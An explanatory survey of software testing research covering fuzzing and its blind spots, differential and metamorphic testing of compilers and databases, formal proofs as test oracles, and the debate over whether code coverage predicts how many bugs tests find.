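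A fuzzer quickly finds the bugs that many inputs trigger, leaving those that few inputs trigger. Coverage follows a similar pattern. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier experiments in which coverage rose sharply at first and then grew with the logarithm of time, so each further gain of the same size multiplied the total time needed.

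### Code that the fuzzer never reaches

More machines help find bugs the fuzzer can reach, though slowly. The three projects Antonio Morales describes in the GitHub article had bugs in places where the fuzzer never went or had no guidance.

GStreamer, the multimedia library, reached its 19% coverage with only two active fuzzing programs, whereas OpenSSL had 139. Covering more of GStreamer required new harnesses, which apparently nobody had written. Morales suspects that developers often treat fuzzing as a checklist item and assume that a project is safe once it has joined OSS-Fuzz. Some projects in OSS-Fuzz don't compile, so they aren't being fuzzed.

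Poppler, a library that displays PDF files, looked much better, with 16 fuzzing programs and about 60% coverage. But it relies on other libraries for fonts, graphics and images, and the build did not appear to measure coverage inside them, so the fuzzer could not detect when an input did something new there. The standard Ubuntu document viewer uses Poppler for PDFs and DjVuLibre for DjVu, an old format for scanned documents. Ubuntu installed DjVuLibre by default, but the OSS-Fuzz build didn't include it. Morales found a critical vulnerability in DjVuLibre, and a colleague, Kevin Backhouse, used it to build an attack that took over a computer when the user opened a malicious file.

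The third project, Exiv2, reads and writes the information attached to photographs, such as the date and camera model. Fuzzing had already uncovered several vulnerabilities in it. More turned up after it had spent over three years on OSS-Fuzz, because people who fuzz media software concentrate on the code that reads files and neglect the code that writes them. The reading code is the obvious target because an attacker can send someone a malicious file. But a website that makes thumbnails or converts uploaded images also runs the writing code, often unattended.

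Morales recommends getting coverage above 90% before trying anything more sophisticated. This usually means writing harnesses for neglected code, and sometimes removing obstacles such as checksums, which make a program reject nearly every mutated file. It can also mean deliberately making operations fail, such as requests for memory. In 1995, Miller and colleagues crashed almost half of the programs they tested that way.

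### Inputs that are too large and runs that are too long

Fuzzers need to be fast, so they limit the size of each input and the length of each run. AFL usually limits inputs to 1 megabyte. One bug in libxml2, a widely used XML parser, is triggered only by an input of more than 2 gigabytes, about 2,000 times that limit. Raising the limit would slow each run and enlarge the search, since there are 256ⁿ possible inputs of n bytes.

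Time limits are just as strict, typically 1 to 10 milliseconds per run. The reason, according to AFL's documentation, is that a slow input might add 1% to coverage while making the fuzzer a hundred times slower, and there may be a faster way to reach the same code. A short limit is reasonable for most bugs, but it prevents the fuzzer from finding any that take longer to develop.

Backhouse found an extreme case in Poppler. The program counts how many places are using an object and releases the object's memory when the count reaches zero. The counter has 32 bits, so after about 4.3 billion additions it wraps around to zero while the object is still in use. The demonstration took 12 hours, more than 4 million times as long as a 10-millisecond limit. Even without the limit, coverage would offer little help, because AFL's top bucket starts at 128 repeats and its feedback cannot show steady progress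 from a few hundred additions towards 4.3 billion. For bugs like this, Morales suggests analysing the code without running it, or having someone read it.

### Sequences and values that look the same

A fuzzer can miss bugs within its reach and limits by discarding the inputs that lead to them. For example, a program's main loop, A, might call two plugins, B and C. An input that calls B first takes the route A → B → A → C → A, while one that calls C first takes A → C → A → B → A. Both routes contain the same four transitions (A to B, B to A, A to C, and C to A), once each. The table of transitions is identical for both, so AFL keeps whichever input comes first and discards the other. If B fails only when C has already changed some shared setting, the fuzzer may discard an input that was one small change away from the bug.

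Tracking transitions, usually called edge coverage, captures some differences in order. It distinguishes A → B → C → D → E from A → B → D → C → E because the second route goes directly from B to D. It doesn't capture the order when the program keeps returning to the same place, as programs with a main loop do.

Context-sensitive coverage addresses this by recording how the program reached each transition. AFL++, the successor to AFL, has two versions. One combines each transition with the chain of active function calls. The other combines each block with the few blocks before it. If the fuzzer records two previous blocks, the first route contains the sequence B, A, C and the second contains C, A, B, so it would keep both inputs.

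But the number of combinations grows quickly, and many can never occur. Morales considers 60% a very good result for context-sensitive coverage, compared with a target of 90% for ordinary coverage.

Morales's remedy for bugs that depend on a variable's value is the value coverage proposed for the web-server bug. A tester can add it to an ordinary fuzzer with a small function that takes a different branch for each range of the variable's values. If each range is twice as wide as the one before, the padding of 4,312 that triggers the bug falls between 4,096 and 8,191. Once the fuzzer has kept an input from that range, it has 4,096 values left to try instead of 4.3 billion. The Clang compiler can also trace divisions, but a tester can turn this on only for a whole file or function, not for a chosen variable.

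### Hints about the program's state

A tester who understands the program can give the fuzzer more specific hints. A maze game is the standard example. A fuzzer soon covers the code for moving in all four directions and checking for walls. After that, coverage is the same whether the player is at the start or one step from the exit. IJON, a tool from 2020, lets a programmer add a line that makes the fuzzer treat each new position in the maze as new coverage, so it can explore the maze square by square. In a set of programs from a hacking contest, IJON found ten vulnerabilities that other leading tools had missed.

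Writing these hints takes an expert, so for years nobody had tested them on a large scale. *AIJon* (Vadayath, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had language models write them instead. One OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, proposed hints for each function, and another, o3, reviewed them. The researchers compared fuzzing with these hints to plain AFL++ on Magma, a benchmark that puts 138 bugs modelled on real ones into nine open-source projects. Magma records both when a program reaches each bug and when it triggers it, so the comparison could measure the two separately.

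The hints sped up the discovery of 16 bugs and slowed it down for 18, although the researchers had expected them to help. Over ten 24-hour trials, AFL++ triggered 38 bugs without hints and 34 with them. Hints that the researchers wrote by hand gave similarly mixed results and triggered 37 bugs, so the quality of the writing wasn't the cause.

This is partly because a fuzzer has a limited number of runs, and every hint draws some of them towards one piece of code. With the handwritten hints, the fuzzer triggered a bug in an image library after reaching it 4 million times, then reached it another 60 million times by the end of the day. It reached a bug in libxml2 about 400,000 times without triggering it, whereas plain AFL++ reached that bug 7 million times. Giving each bug its own copy of the program, with hints for that bug alone, helped only in some cases. Some hints were also useless. One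 tracked a variable that had the same value in 2,978 of the 2,995 inputs the fuzzer had saved there.

The experiment also shows how often a fuzzer can reach a bug without triggering it. In 24 hours AFL++ reached 72 of the planted bugs in at least half of its trials, but it triggered only 38 in all its trials combined. With handwritten hints, the fuzzer ran the code containing one OpenSSL bug over a billion times a day on average without ever triggering the bug. The researchers had placed the hints using Magma's record of where the bugs were, which testers of real software don't have.

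### What a million sessions found

Laboratory trials last a day, whereas OSS-Fuzz has been testing some projects for years. Shirai and colleagues analysed about 1.12 million of its fuzzing sessions, covering 878 projects. Sessions last around ten minutes by default. Fuzzing found a bug in 36% of projects in their first session after joining, and in 20% in their second. The share fell below 5% at the 26th session and then levelled off at a median of about 2.2%. At that rate, a project that runs one session a day has one that finds a bug every month and a half.

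Early on, fuzzing mostly found old bugs. Later finds are harder to interpret because the software keeps changing. Shirai and colleagues cite an earlier study in which recent code changes had introduced 77% of the bugs that fuzzing found. A fuzzer that still finds bugs steadily after several years may therefore be catching new mistakes soon after programmers make them, rather than still working through the old ones.

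Changes in coverage fit this reading. The table shows what happened to coverage in sessions that did and didn't find a bug.

| Coverage during the session | Sessions that found a bug | Sessions that found none |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | 51.6% | 20.6% |
| Stayed the same | 20.5% | 61.0% |
| Fell | 27.9% | 18.4% |

Coverage was also more likely to fall in sessions that found a bug, which suggests that new coverage isn't the only thing that leads to bugs. The falls probably happened because programmers had just changed a lot of code, which can both lower coverage and introduce bugs. Coverage didn't change in about a fifth of the sessions that found a bug. These figures are approximate because OSS-Fuzz measures coverage only once a day and the researchers could match only 5,465 bug reports to the right measurements.

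Coverage can also fall even though the fuzzer hasn't changed. In Mbed TLS, an encryption library, the tests ran nearly the same number of lines across more than 2,000 measurements while the program grew, so the percentage of lines covered steadily declined.

### Harnesses that fall behind

Developers write a harness for the current version of a program, and the program then changes. Görz and colleagues studied 9,609 versions of harnesses from 342 projects to see how their effectiveness changed over time. Harnesses that nobody updated held up surprisingly well on average, with only a slight drop in coverage, and the number of bugs found per line of changed code stayed fairly stable. But these averages exclude harnesses that had stopped working completely. Some of the others declined badly, with about 5% losing more than five percentage points of coverage within six months of their last update.

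The curl project, whose software transfers data for many other programs, lost about a year of effective fuzzing this way. At the end of 2022, OpenSSL stopped compiling in curl's fuzzing build. Some of the harnesses still worked, so OSS-Fuzz didn't report a failure, and the developers didn't fix the problem until early 2024.

Görz and colleagues examined 322 cases in detail, most of them sharp drops in coverage. As they had expected, a common cause was new or changed code that the harness handled poorly. But in nearly half the cases, the collection of saved inputs had shrunk or was already tiny, often because the measuring tool had run out of time or memory. OSS-Fuzz ignored these errors and published the partial results as if they were complete. One collection for the administration tool sudo shrank from about 12,000 inputs to 21.

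Updating a harness had little immediate effect on the coverage percentage, but a burst of bug discoveries followed, and it remained after the researchers allowed for the amount of code that had changed. Coverage can also be high when almost no fuzzing is taking place. Görz and colleagues describe a project whose sample inputs cover 80% of the code, but which checks every file for tampering and so rejects every mutated input. The 80% comes entirely from the sample inputs. The researchers have since added the number of saved inputs to the reports that OSS-Fuzz projects receive, which makes this problem easier to spot.

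## Checking output without a specification, 1998 to 2026

Testers without a specification can still catch more than crashes by looking for contradictions. If two programs that should agree give different answers, or one program gives two answers that can't both be right, there is a bug somewhere, even if nobody knows the correct answer. Two papers from 1998 described general ways of doing this.

### Several programs, one input

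William McKeeman tested compilers at the computer maker Digital. A compiler translates programmers' code into instructions for a processor, so a faulty one can put bugs into correct programs. *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes giving several compilers the same randomly generated C program, running the translated versions and comparing what they print. This is an example of differential testing, in which testers give several implementations the same input and treat disagreement as a sign of a bug.

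McKeeman reports that the method found some basic mistakes. One compiler treated `if (1.1)` as false, although any nonzero number is true in C. Another rejected `1 == 1 == 1` as a syntax error. Nested parentheses caused a false error message at 10 levels, crashed a compiler at 100, and brought down the whole server at 10,000.

Differential testing would probably catch the wrong answer in the patched web-server function. A second server written independently from the same specification should return 0 for a padding of 4,312, while the patched function returns 10. The tester still has to try that padding and then read the specification to learn which server is right.

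But two correct compilers can disagree about the same program, because the C standard leaves some choices to the compiler. McKeeman's system reran suspicious programs with extra checks and discarded those that broke the rules of C.

### How Csmith writes a valid program

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a program generator designed to avoid such false alarms by producing only C programs that have a single meaning. This is difficult because the C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, such as signed integer overflow, after which the program may do anything. It lists another 52 kinds of behaviour for which the compiler may choose between several options.

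Csmith builds a program in small steps:

1. Pick a random construct that C allows at this point, such as an assignment, a loop or a function call.
2. Fill it in with existing variables and functions, or create new ones.
3. Work out what each pointer could refer to and which variables the new code reads and writes. If the code could break a rule, discard it and try again.
4. Put risky arithmetic inside small functions that check for problems such as overflow when the program runs.
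5. Finish by printing a checksum, a single number calculated from the program's variables.

The tester compiles the program with several compilers and compares the checksums. With three or more compilers, a majority vote shows which one is probably wrong.

Over three years the researchers reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. For example, the version of GCC in one Ubuntu release mistranslated a function that checks whether 1 is greater than 255, making it return true.

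Adding 10,000 of Csmith's random programs to GCC's own test suite raised line coverage only from 75.13% to 75.58%, and branch coverage from 46.26% to 47.11%. Yang and colleagues had expected the programs to reach parts of the compilers that the existing tests missed. The three years of testing had used far more than 10,000 programs, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that many of the bugs were in code that GCC's tests already ran. The researchers' best guess was that line and branch coverage are too shallow to register the unusual combinations of language features in Csmith's programs.

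### When the programs share a mistake

Majority voting works only if different programs make different mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in the 1980s with 27 programs that people at two universities had written from one specification. They ran each program on a million random inputs and found that programs failed on the same inputs surprisingly often.

Yang and colleagues saw no sign of this in compilers. They never found two unrelated compilers giving the same wrong output, perhaps because compilers differ so much internally. However, they would not have noticed if every compiler had given the same wrong output.

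The risk is greater when the versions share code. A database can usually run a query in several ways, and testers can compare the results. But *Detecting Logic Bugs of Join Optimizations in DBMS* (2026) points out that some bugs make several of these methods return the same wrong result.

### Related inputs, one program

Often there is only one program to test. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed comparing its answers to related inputs. A metamorphic relation is a rule that links those answers, and a tester can check it without knowing what either answer should be. The sine function from trigonometry has a simple one:

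sin(x) = sin(π − x)

Suppose a program calculates sines with the formula x − x³/6 + x⁵/120, which is accurate only for small values of x. It returns 0.8417 for x = 1 and 0.8800 for x = π − 1, or about 2.1416. The two results should be equal, so at least one is wrong.

A relation checks only the property it expresses. A program that always returned twice the correct sine would pass this test. A second relation, sin²(x) + sin²(π/2 − x) = 1, would catch that error, because the sum would be 4. But a program that got the sign of every answer wrong would satisfy both relations.

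Chen and colleagues wanted to learn more from tests that had passed. One of their examples is a function that finds a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the part it searches. The list is 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, and a search for 25 correctly returns position 6. But whenever the function moves to the right half, it starts one place too far along. The method also searches for the two neighbours of 25, which are 18 and 40. The results should be positions 5 and 7, but the faulty function reports that neither number is in the list.

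They also considered a program that finds the shortest route between two points, A and B, on a large map. Checking that no shorter route exists could take as much work as finding the route. But if every road is two-way, the distance from A to B must equal the distance from B to A. The distances from A to a stop along the route and from that stop to B must also add up to the total.

### Deleting code that didn't run

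A metamorphic relation for a compiler needs two programs that should behave the same. Proving that two programs agree on every possible input is very hard, so Le, Afshari and Su, in *Compiler Validation via Equivalence Modulo Inputs* (2014), required them to agree only on a chosen set of inputs, I:

P and Q are equivalent modulo I if P(i) = Q(i) for every i in I

Orion, a tool for testing compilers, runs a program on chosen inputs, uses coverage data to find code that didn't run, and deletes some of that code at random. The shortened program must behave exactly like the original on those inputs. But the compiler has to translate both programs for all possible inputs, and the missing code can lead it to optimise the rest differently. If the two translated programs give different outputs on one of the chosen inputs, the compiler has a bug.

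One case began with a test from GCC's own collection that every compiler handled correctly. The test contains a function with ten checks, each of which stops the program if a value is wrong. All the values are correct, so none of the ten stop commands runs. Orion deleted five of them, which made the function short enough for Clang, LLVM's C compiler, to copy into the place that called it. The copying brought two optimisations into conflict. The first fetched a three-byte record by reading four bytes at once. The second treated that read as an error in the program and left out the instructions that filled in the record.

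Orion led to 147 confirmed bug reports for GCC and LLVM in eleven months, most of them for wrong translations rather than crashes. The method needs only one compiler and can start from real programs.

### Three queries that must add up

Databases have the same problem as compilers. A random query generator can crash a database, but it doesn't detect when a result is missing a row. Differential testing helps only if two databases follow the same rules, and they often don't. *Finding Bugs in Database Systems via Query Partitioning* (2020), a talk by Manuel Rigger and Zhendong Su, quotes a statement that Cockroach Labs could not use Postgres to check its own database because the two interpret some queries slightly differently.

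*Testing Database Engines via Pivoted Query Synthesis* (2020) describes Rigger and Su's first method, which picks a row and builds a query with a condition that the row meets. If the row is missing from the result, the database has a bug. By late 2020, Rigger and Su had found 96 bugs this way, and database developers had fixed 78 of them.

In the paper behind the talk, Rigger and Su (2020) introduced ternary logic partitioning. In SQL, the language of most databases, a condition can be true, false or null, where null means unknown. Every row must fall into exactly one of these groups. Take a table of three people and the condition "age > 30":

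| Name | Age | Condition | Query that should return the row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 42 | True | `WHERE age > 30` |
| Ben | 25 | False | `WHERE NOT (age > 30)` |
| Cleo | Missing | Null | `WHERE (age > 30) IS NULL` |

The tester runs all three queries, combines the results and compares them with the whole table. If the combined result has two rows or four instead of three, the database has lost a row or counted one twice.

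The method found a bug in MySQL using two tables, one containing only 0.0 and the other only −0.0. Joining them gives a single row, but that row was missing from all three results when the condition was "the two numbers are equal". Rigger (2022), in *How to test software without writing tests*, notes that people might disagree about whether 0.0 equals −0.0. The check doesn't depend on who is right, because the row has to appear in one of the three results.

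But the check can't detect a row in the wrong group. If the database treated 25 as greater than 30, Ben would move from the second result to the first, and the total would still be three rows.

Rigger and Su reported 175 bugs from this testing campaign, and developers had fixed 125 of them by the time of the paper. Logic bugs accounted for 77 of the total, and the rest were errors or crashes. A third method runs a query normally, then has the database evaluate the query's condition separately for every row and count how often it is true. The database has less room to optimise the second query, so a different count suggests a faulty optimisation. Keles and Goldstein (2026) report in *DIRT* that this method found 51 such bugs and that the first method found at least 121, more than the 2020 count.

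### False alarms and the work of writing relations

These counts come from mature databases. Keles and Goldstein looked at Turso, a database still under development, and found that the same methods can be nearly useless there. They first ran the version of Rigger's testing tool, SQLancer, that targets SQLite, the established database that Turso imitates. It found one new bug, and 96.5% of its reports were false alarms, mostly because the queries used features that Turso didn't have yet. A version adapted to Turso found six new bugs, and 58% of its reports were false alarms.

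Keles and Goldstein built the tester into the database, Turso, instead. It generates only queries that Turso supports, and developers can add a relation whenever they add a feature. The tester found 23 confirmed bugs. In one test, it inserted a row and then ran a delete command whose condition was always false. The command should have deleted nothing, but the row disappeared.

Somebody still has to think of each relation. Each new kind of check in SQLancer has been the subject of its own research paper. Researchers have long hoped to automate this work with machine learning. *Using Machine Learning to Generate Test Oracles* (Fontes and Gay, 2021) reviewed 22 attempts from 2002 to 2020. About 55% aimed to predict the correct output, 27% to produce metamorphic relations, and 18% to predict directly whether a test should pass.

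The results looked promising, but many of the programs were toy examples, and the methods needed a lot of training data that people often had to prepare. More than half of the studies judged their oracles by mutation score, which doesn't count false alarms, so it doesn't measure precision. As the Turso results show, precision can determine whether developers can use a tool.

### Proof as an oracle

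A formal proof can cover every input at once. The programmer states mathematically what the program should do, and a proof checker confirms each step of the argument that the program does it. If the proof is sound, the code it covers has no untriggered faults of the kind it rules out. No sound proof could show that the original web-server function never divides by zero, because the proof would have to cover a padding of 4,312.

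Yang and colleagues spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert, a C compiler with machine-checked proofs that its optimisations preserve a program's meaning. They found six bugs that produced wrong code in the compiler's first stage, which had no proof at the time. They also found a gap in CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor, which left out the size limit on a number in one instruction. But they found no bugs in the optimisation stage, where every other compiler they tested had them. Le and colleagues later tested CompCert and also found problems only outside the verified parts.

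In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three systems that run across several computers and have proofs of correctness. They found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers. The bugs were in the specifications, the supporting tools, and the code connecting the proved part to the rest of the computer (quoted in Faria, 2017). They found none in the proved protocols after more than eight months of looking.

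Kim Morrison used the AI coding tool Claude Code to write lean-zip, a compression library, in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof checker. According to *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026), the library's main theorem is that compressing and then decompressing any data under 1 gibibyte returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a blog post from April 2026, describes how a researcher fuzzed the library. In 105 million runs, the fuzzing found no memory errors in the library's own code. It did find a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program relies on. It also found that a part of lean-zip with no proof could be used to make the library stop working.

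The theorem relates two operations, so it has the same weakness as the sine relation. Taken alone, it would also hold for a "compressor" that returned its input unchanged.

### A correct proof of the wrong thing

*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote in SPARK, a language designed for proofs. The software included FrodoKEM, a method for exchanging encryption keys that comes in several sizes. The code packed two bits into each number, which is right for the smallest size but wrong for the larger ones. Every proof succeeded, and the code passed the standard test examples for the smallest size, which list the correct outputs. Only the examples for the larger sizes exposed the mistake.

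*Pre-QED* (2026) proposes using the fuzz harness, which many projects already have, as a specification. Its system proves that the harness would succeed on all inputs up to a set limit, instead of running it on billions of inputs. The proofs are typically about 600,000 lines long, but a machine checks them, so people hardly need to review them.

This removes the luck from fuzzing, but the proof covers only the calls that the harness makes and establishes only what the harness and the theorem state. If a harness for the patched web-server function checked only for crashes, the proof would succeed even though the function still returned 10 instead of 0. So a proof can rule out faults that tests never triggered, but it won't reveal a failure that the checks don't recognise unless someone adds the missing requirement to the specification.

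Proof checkers also have bugs. In September 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, a bogus proof that the proof checker Lean marked as correct because of a bug in every stable version up to 4.33.1. Anthropic's genuine Lean proof of the theorem is 13 million lines long.

Two months later, *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) applied differential testing to the checkers. The researchers compared several widely used ones with checkers that had themselves been proved correct. One of the widely used checkers accepted a proof that this formula can never be true:

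(x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or x₂)

In fact it is true whenever x₂ is true. In another case, the verified checker also accepted a proof that was valid, but for a different problem from the one in the input.

Proving software correct may not reveal many new bugs if people have already tested it well. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) reports that a large effort to verify the Rust programming language's core code found no new memory-safety vulnerabilities. The effort did find that some arithmetic operations gave incorrect results and that some safety notes were missing or inaccurate. The main benefit is a guarantee that certain kinds of error can't occur in the verified functions, whatever the input.

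Language models can help to find mistakes in specifications. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark that asks AI agents to write software and prove it correct, also lets them try to prove that a specification is faulty, for example by showing that it contradicts another specification or that no program could satisfy it. The benchmark's 43 released projects turned out to contain 38 faulty specifications. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 found 33 of them and OpenAI's Codex found 30, including 25 that both found. In one project, seven specifications were false because their writers had left out conditions on the inputs. An agent can prove that a specification contradicts itself without any outside judgement of what the program is for. FrodoKEM's specification had no such contradiction, so finding its mistake required comparing it with the published standard.

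## The dispute over what coverage predicts, 2014 to 2022

Few projects have a formal specification, so developers usually judge their tests by coverage. This makes sense only if tests with higher coverage catch more bugs. Two papers from the same 2014 conference reached opposite conclusions about whether they do, and researchers were still trying to reconcile the results years later.

### 31,000 test suites

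Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, studied five Java programs, including a compiler, a database and a library for handling dates. Each program had between 80,000 and 724,000 lines of code and between 628 and 7,947 tests written by its developers. The researchers picked from these tests at random to form 31,000 new test suites, or collections of tests. For each program, they made 1,000 suites of 3 tests, 1,000 of 10, 1,000 of 30 and so on, up to 3,000 tests where the program had enough.

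To measure how good each suite was, they used mutation testing. A tool planted about 148,000 small faults across the five programs, and each suite received two scores:

raw score = faults caught / all detectable faults

normalised score = faults caught / detectable faults in the code that the suite ran

Suppose one suite runs half the code and catches 80% of the faults there, while another runs 60% and catches 70%. If the faults are evenly spread, the raw scores are 40% and 42%. The second suite catches slightly more faults overall, but the first catches a larger share of the faults in the code it runs. The normalised score excludes faults in code the suite never reaches, so it depends only on whether the remaining faults infect the state, propagate and are revealed.

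Because nobody could check by hand which planted faults were impossible to detect, Inozemtseva and Holmes left out every fault that a program's full suite missed, up to 35% of the total. This also removed faults in code that no test ran and faults whose effects no assertion checked. The study could compare suites, but it couldn't measure weaknesses that all of a program's tests shared.

They measured the relationship between coverage and each score with a statistic called Kendall's tau. It considers every possible pair of suites. A pair agrees if the suite with more coverage also has the higher score, and disagrees if it has the lower one:

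tau = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs

A tau of 1 means coverage and score put the suites in the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. With suites of all sizes mixed together, tau was between 0.79 and 0.95 for the raw score, and between 0.50 and 0.84 for the normalised score in four programs. In the fifth, the database HSQLDB, tau for the normalised score was −0.35, because suites with higher coverage ran a lot of extra code but caught few of the faults in it.

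When the researchers compared only suites with the same number of tests, the correlations fell. They were generally moderate (0.4 to 0.7) for the raw score and low (below 0.4) for the normalised one, but results varied widely between programs. In Joda Time, the date library, tau dropped from at least 0.80 to roughly zero. In Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, tau for the raw score dropped from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that low coverage can reveal undertested code, but that high coverage doesn't show that a suite is effective, so developers shouldn't use coverage as a target.

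### How suite size can create a correlation

The table lists 12 invented test suites for a program with 100 planted faults, with each suite's coverage and the number of faults it caught.

| Tests in the suite | Suite A | Suite B | Suite C | Suite D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20%, 11 faults | 22%, 13 faults | 24%, 10 faults | 26%, 12 faults |
| 100 | 40%, 31 faults | 42%, 33 faults | 44%, 30 faults | 46%, 32 faults |
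| 1,000 | 60%, 51 faults | 62%, 53 faults | 64%, 50 faults | 66%, 52 faults |

The 12 suites form 66 pairs. The suite with more coverage caught more faults in 57 of them and fewer in 9, so tau is (57 − 9) / 66, or 0.73. But within each row, it caught more faults in three of the six pairs and fewer in the other three, so tau is 0.

A tester can guess from a suite's 44% coverage that it catches about 30 faults, but the coverage adds nothing to the guess if the tester already knows that the suite has 100 tests. Larger suites both cover more code and catch more faults, which is enough to produce the overall correlation.

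The results for Joda Time looked much like this table, and many readers took them to be the general rule. Wilson (2021), in a review with the same title as the original paper, concluded that most of the predictive value comes from the number of tests rather than their coverage.

### The case for coverage

All sides in this dispute accept that a test can't catch a bug in code it never runs. They disagree about whether coverage is useful for anything beyond showing which code the tests miss.

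Gopinath, Jensen and Groce (2014) argued in *Code Coverage for Suite Evaluation by Developers* that most research had asked the wrong question. Researchers often compare many suites for one program, but a developer usually has one suite and wants to know whether it needs more work. Gopinath and colleagues therefore compared suites across hundreds of open-source Java projects. Statement coverage was the best predictor of the share of planted faults a suite caught, ahead of branch and path coverage, both for the projects' own tests and for tests generated by a tool called Randoop.

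One analysis found that knowing a test suite's size did not make predictions more accurate once coverage was taken into account. Inozemtseva and Holmes replied that this result is hard to interpret because size and coverage rise together, so size may add little to the prediction even if it matters. The projects analyzed were also mostly small, typically with fewer than 1,000 lines.

These findings are compatible with the Joda Time result. Coverage can vary widely between projects, but suites of the same size for the same program tend to have similar coverage. Coverage could therefore distinguish a badly tested project from a well-tested one without distinguishing between two suites of 100 tests for the same program.

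A moderate correlation can also be more useful than it sounds. Groce and colleagues point out that with a tau of 0.3, the suite with more coverage is about twice as likely to be the better of the two as the worse. The pairs would split roughly 65 to 35. At 0.46, the lowest figure for Apache POI with suite size held fixed, the odds are 2.7 to 1.

But they also warn that planted faults may make coverage look like a better predictor than it is. Mutation tools usually plant at least one fault in every statement, so a suite that runs more statements automatically reaches more faults. Real bugs may be spread much less evenly.

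In *Code Coverage and Test Suite Effectiveness*, Kochhar, Thung and Lo (2015) used 67 real bugs from Apache HTTPClient and 92 from Rhino, Mozilla's JavaScript engine. They generated suites of up to about 4,000 tests and checked whether each suite failed on the buggy version. The correlation between coverage and detection was 0.57 to 0.60 for HTTPClient and 0.74 to 0.77 for Rhino. They didn't hold suite size fixed, so size could explain part of these correlations. Size alone was a better predictor than coverage for HTTPClient (0.70) and a worse one for Rhino (0.37).

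### Why holding size fixed can mislead

In 2020, Gopinath and Holmes, who had each co-written one of the two opposing papers, tried to settle the question together. In *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) argue that researchers shouldn't hold test set size fixed in this way.

Test suite size may be part of how coverage helps. Suppose a developer sees that no test runs a certain branch and writes one that does. Coverage goes up, the suite gets larger, and it may catch another bug. Comparing only suites of equal size ignores this benefit. The correlations alone can't show whether size is a confounding factor or a step between coverage and bug detection.

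Holding size fixed also limits how much coverage can vary. In the invented table, coverage ranges from 20% to 66% overall but varies by only six percentage points within a row. If size completely determined coverage, all suites of the same size would have the same coverage, and there would be no correlation to calculate.

The number of tests is also arbitrary, because a developer can merge 100 tests into one without changing what they check. Developers write tests for a new feature, a reported bug or a gap in coverage, rather than choosing them at random until they have 100.

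Chen and colleagues also describe a statistical trap in studies that look at one bug at a time. A suite either catches the bug or doesn't, and this limits how strong the correlation can be. If p is the probability that a suite catches the bug, and the other measure follows a bell curve, the highest possible correlation is

r_max = e^(−z²/2) / √(2πp(1 − p))

where z is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area above it. The maximum is about 0.8 when p is 0.5, and it falls as p approaches 0 or 1.

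One of their examples is a bug in the Closure compiler that 23 of 6,068 tests catch. A random suite with 10% of the tests misses the bug only if it leaves out all 23, which has a probability of about 0.9²³, or 9%. Because the other 91% of suites catch it, even a perfect predictor couldn't have a correlation above 0.56, which researchers would normally call moderate.

This problem may have led Kochhar and colleagues to underestimate the correlations. It doesn't explain the 2014 drop, because Inozemtseva and Holmes scored each suite on thousands of faults, not one.

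The most direct evidence for coverage comes from Chen and colleagues' own experiment on 231 real bugs in Java programs. For each bug, they went through the developers' tests in random order and kept only those that increased coverage. They repeated this 100 times and compared the resulting suites with random suites of the same size. On average, the suites chosen for coverage were more likely to catch the bug. Until they reached maximum coverage, they also did at least as well as suites chosen to catch planted faults. After that, coverage could no longer guide the choice, and adding tests that caught more planted faults gave the best results.

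### Which fuzzer is better?

This dispute matters to fuzzer developers, who would like to conclude that a new fuzzer will find more bugs than an old one if it covers more code. Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022), in *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, tested this by running each of ten fuzzers on each of 24 programs 20 times, for 23 hours per run, which took about 13 years of processor time. The runs produced 341,595 bug reports, which the researchers reduced to 235 distinct bugs.

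Coverage and the number of bugs found rose together, with an average correlation of 0.91. Some of this correlation is automatic, because neither total can fall during a run. Running time has the same effect here as suite size has in the invented table.

Choosing a fuzzer means comparing several after the same amount of time. When the researchers ranked the ten fuzzers by coverage and by bugs found, the two rankings had a correlation of only about 0.5. In pairs of fuzzers that differed clearly on both measures, the one with more coverage usually found more bugs, but on roughly 10% to 20% of programs it found fewer.

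This is partly because fuzzers keep finding bugs long after their coverage has mostly stopped growing. In the first 15 minutes, they covered most of the branches they would ever reach.

*In Bugs We Trust* (Madadi, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that Böhme also worked on, gives another reason: rankings based on bugs are themselves unreliable. The team repeatedly split the programs into two random halves, ranked the fuzzers on each half and measured how well the two rankings agreed. They used most of the 2022 data, which came from Google's FuzzBench platform, and new runs on Magma, the collection of known bugs from the experiment with language-model hints.

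| Ranking on one half | Ranking on the other half | Agreement on FuzzBench | Agreement on Magma |
|---|---|---|---|
| By coverage | By coverage | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| By bugs | By bugs | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| By coverage | By bugs | 0.63 | 0.61 |

On FuzzBench, ranking fuzzers by coverage was a better way to predict which would find the most bugs in the other programs than ranking them by bugs found. Bugs are rare and often need very specific inputs to trigger, so luck has a large effect on the counts. On Magma, which has more bugs per program that fuzzers can find, the two rankings predicted about equally well. Much of the disagreement from 2022 may therefore be due to noise in the bug counts rather than a failure of coverage.

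But these benchmarks largely leave out bugs that don't cause a crash or a sanitizer report, so they can't show whether a fuzzer with more coverage is better at finding wrong answers.

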